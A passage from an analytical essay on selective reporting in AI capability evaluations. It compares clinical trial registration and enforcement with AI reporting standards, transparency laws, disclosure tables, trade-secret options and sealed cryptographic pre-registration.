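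In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two successful trials are among the 12. That range is close to the earlier 57%.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration stopped investigators from choosing outcomes after seeing the data. No early trial had registered and every later one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons, because about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to rule out. Also, by my count from their table, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov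 opened in 2000, so most of the later trials probably registered partway through. Registration can't have shaped the original plans of those trials, though it could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end.

### When nobody enforces the rules

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked whether investigators reported the outcomes they had planned. It compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the trials' protocols or registry entries. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting rules, yet 58 of the reports (87%) had discrepancies that broke them. Thirteen reports left out a planned main outcome. Across the 67 trials, investigators also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring that they were new.

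Goldacre and colleagues counted a change of plan as correct reporting if the investigators declared it, so these figures exclude declared changes. But the researchers didn't judge whether each discrepancy misled anyone, and some of the missing secondary outcomes may not have mattered. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, none in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

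Sponsors of clinical trials also don't always post their results. In March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared not to have submitted required results. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the studies the agency reviewed still had no results posted after their deadline.

Even a poorly enforced registry lets outsiders find out what went wrong, as the FDA's files did for antidepressants. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each trial. Outsiders could not check an AI lab's capability report this way, because there is no dated plan to compare it with.

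### Voluntary standards for AI reports

The most detailed AI counterpart to CONSORT is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think the criteria would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, including AI self-improvement.

If a developer ran only part of a longer test, STREAM requires it to give the size of the full test and explain how it chose the part. The developer should also explain how it handled questions with ambiguous answers, how many times it ran the test, and whether it used methods such as taking the best of several answers. For human judges, it should give their qualifications, whether they knew who had produced each answer, and how often they agreed. For a model judge, it should state whether anyone checked the verdicts against human experts,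 and give the result. It should give similar details about human comparison groups, including how much time, help and pay they had. It should also state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had registered this in advance.

STREAM applies only to the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria and still leave out every test that went badly. The criteria also don't cover how common each kind of task is in real use.

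*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published shortly before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. For example, no developer stated concretely which results would have overturned its conclusions. These reports are well over a year old, and newer ones may be better.

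One of their examples concerns a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point gain that the easier version had hidden.

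Jo and Wilson propose a voluntary evaluation card on which researchers document and justify the assumptions behind a score. They point out that a simple average treats every question as equally informative about the model's capability. To justify that assumption, an evaluator would need to explain which task population the mix of questions represents. The separate *Evaluation Cards* format, also voluntary, covers the rules for including and excluding tasks.

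### Proposals for measuring automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organization GovAI, suggests 14 measures that companies, governments or outside groups could use to track how far AI is automating AI research. One compares people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that the gaps between them probably depend on which tasks the evaluator selects, and recommend using many types of task and stating how skilled the people are. They also warn that companies may omit weak benchmark results.

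Another of the measures could supply the weights that capability reports lack. Companies would use time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their hours among activities. If a lab knew that debugging took 30% of those hours and choosing experiments took 10%, it could weight its test results accordingly, provided the tests used the same categories. Chan and colleagues propose the measure for other reasons, such as tracking how much time people spend overseeing AI, and they don't connect it to test results.

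The other proposal comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe the available evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They recommend collecting indicators more systematically, but doubt that better data would settle the disagreement about where automation is heading, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

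Their report contains a claim that nobody can reweight. A successful machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models can do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. This may well be true, but readers can infer little about his overall output from it unless he also reports what share of his tasks are well chosen.

### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

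Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2026.

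All three cover models that a company uses only internally, which is where most automated AI research takes place. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that developers must plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. It offers a single format that satisfies all three.

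The EU code comes closest to dealing with selection. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it can't send only its best results. But five samples are too few to measure a success rate. A model that fails 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of showing no failures in five samples. The full report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

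None of the three requires a developer to publish how many tasks it attempted, how many tests it ran but left out, or how common each kind of task is in ordinary work. They mainly cover severe risks, so they largely don't apply to a launch post or an essay on research productivity. In January, Toner and colleagues similarly noted that the early transparency laws don't focus on signs of progress in automating AI research.

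### The minimum a reader needs

The table lists what a report must disclose before an outsider can make the corrections described so far. The last column applies these requirements to Anthropic's next-step test from June 2026.

| Disclosure | Correction it makes possible | Anthropic's next-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Task population | Choosing weights from the right body of work | Decisions in open-ended research sessions from January to March 2026; total number not given |
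| Selection rule, and when the developer fixed it | Estimating regression to the mean and ruling out choices made after seeing results | Moments just before a detour; date of the rule not given |
| Numbers eligible, run and excluded | Best and worst cases for the missing tasks | 129 weak and 127 strong moments run; numbers eligible and excluded not given |
| Results by stratum, and each stratum's frequency | Reweighting | 64% at weak moments and about 20% at strong ones; frequencies not given |
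| Attempts per task | Subtracting the luck in a best result | Unclear |
| Human conditions | Allowing for differences in time, tools and number of tries | Researchers doing their normal work with Claude Code; version of Claude not given |
| Judge, and its agreement with blind human judges | Correcting for the judge's errors | A Claude model that saw how each session ended; agreement not given |

The date in the second row matters because a developer may have tried several neutral-looking rules and kept the one that gave the best result. A rule such as "sessions longer than two hours" is easier to trust if the developer wrote it down before running any model.

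A report that makes a comparison must disclose the number of attempts on both sides. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated AI's research ideas as more novel than people's. The experts may have been right about the ideas they saw, but the study compared the best of many AI ideas with a single idea from each person. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that such studies report how many ideas each side generated and how the researchers selected among them.

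### The missing share of weak moments

Anthropic's report is better than most on the fourth row because it gives separate win rates for weak and strong moments. But it doesn't give the share of weak moments, so even if these two groups cover every decision, the overall rate could be anywhere between 20% and 64%.

Anthropic could estimate the share of weak moments from a fairly small random sample. Suppose it drew 200 decisions at random from the same sessions, classified them by the definitions it had used for the two sets, and found that 40 were weak and 160 strong. The weak share would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points, and the overall win rate would be 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%. Uncertainty about the share would add only about ±2.4 points to that result, and sampling error in the two win rates would add about ±5.8. The combined interval would run from about 23% to 35%,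 a range of 12 points, compared with 44 points without the sample.

If many of the 200 decisions turned out to be middling, Anthropic would also need a win rate for those. Alternatively, it could run the model on all 200 and publish the result, which would measure the overall rate directly, to within about 6 points, without reweighting.

Other gaps in the table matter too, particularly the judge's error rates. But a reader who filled them all could still calculate only a corrected rate for each stratum, not an overall rate.

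### Trade secrets

Developers can object that disclosing details of their research would help competitors. STREAM lets them withhold sensitive details if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the originals for five years. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss after its work at Anthropic served a similar purpose.

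An outside auditor could also do the reweighting privately. Anthropic could tell the auditor how its researchers' decisions divide among ten categories, and the auditor could publish only the overall win rate. Readers couldn't calculate the ten shares from that one number. With only two categories they could, because an overall rate of 29% and the published win rates of 64% and 20% imply that about 20% of decisions were weak. It's hard to see what a competitor would gain from that figure, although a company may not want to publish how often its researchers go wrong.

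A developer can disclose how many tests it ran and how many succeeded without describing every test. Suppose it describes 12 successful tests and adds that it ran 28 others, 7 of which succeeded. Readers can then calculate a success rate of 19 in 40, or 47.5%, without learning what the 28 tests were. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some of the measures they propose confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry. This would better protect companies' confidentiality, but readers couldn't use an industry total to correct one company's report.

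### Sealed registration

A developer can register its plans without revealing them. It can write down its tasks, selection rule and standard for success in a file, run the file through a cryptographic hash function, and publish the short string of characters that comes out. If the file includes some random text, nobody can guess the contents from the string. When the developer later releases the file or shows it to an auditor, anyone with the file can check that it produces the same string, which it wouldn't if even one word had been changed.

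A developer could seal many plans and open only the one that worked. A public registry should therefore show how many plans each developer has sealed, and developers should report an outcome for every one.

Stopping a developer from rehearsing is harder, because an AI lab can run a benchmark overnight and register it the next morning. A drug company can't run a large trial without patients and hospitals knowing about it. The best protection is to register a test before the model exists. For example, Anthropic could commit now to running the 129 weak and 127 strong moments on every model it releases and publishing both win rates each time. It would then have much less opportunity to drop the test after a disappointing result.

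### Leaks, cost and speed

Publishing test questions is risky because later models may learn the answers. The table doesn't require it, since its entries are rules, counts and rates. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example from each private test, which they argue gives readers valuable insight while preserving many of the benefits of secrecy. But the developer picks the example, so it is another selected result. STREAM addresses this by having the developer state whether the example is typical. Drawing the example at random and then retiring it from the test would be better.

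Most of the table should take little work to fill in. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. A developer should already know how many tasks it ran, how many it excluded and how many attempts it made. The frequencies and the human check on the judge require new work. If an expert needed 15 minutes to classify each of the 200 decisions, all of them would take 50 hours. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August experiment, that would cost $7,500, less than half the cost of running the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment.

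A stronger objection is that developers release models too quickly to prepare full disclosures. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and their criteria include stating how long staff had to consider the results before release. Medicine's 12-month deadline for posting results would be too late here. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by the end of November, so results posted a year later would describe a model that few people still used. The disclosures have to come out with the claim, so some will be incomplete. A developer that hasn't had time to measure something can write "not measured" in that row and fill it in later.
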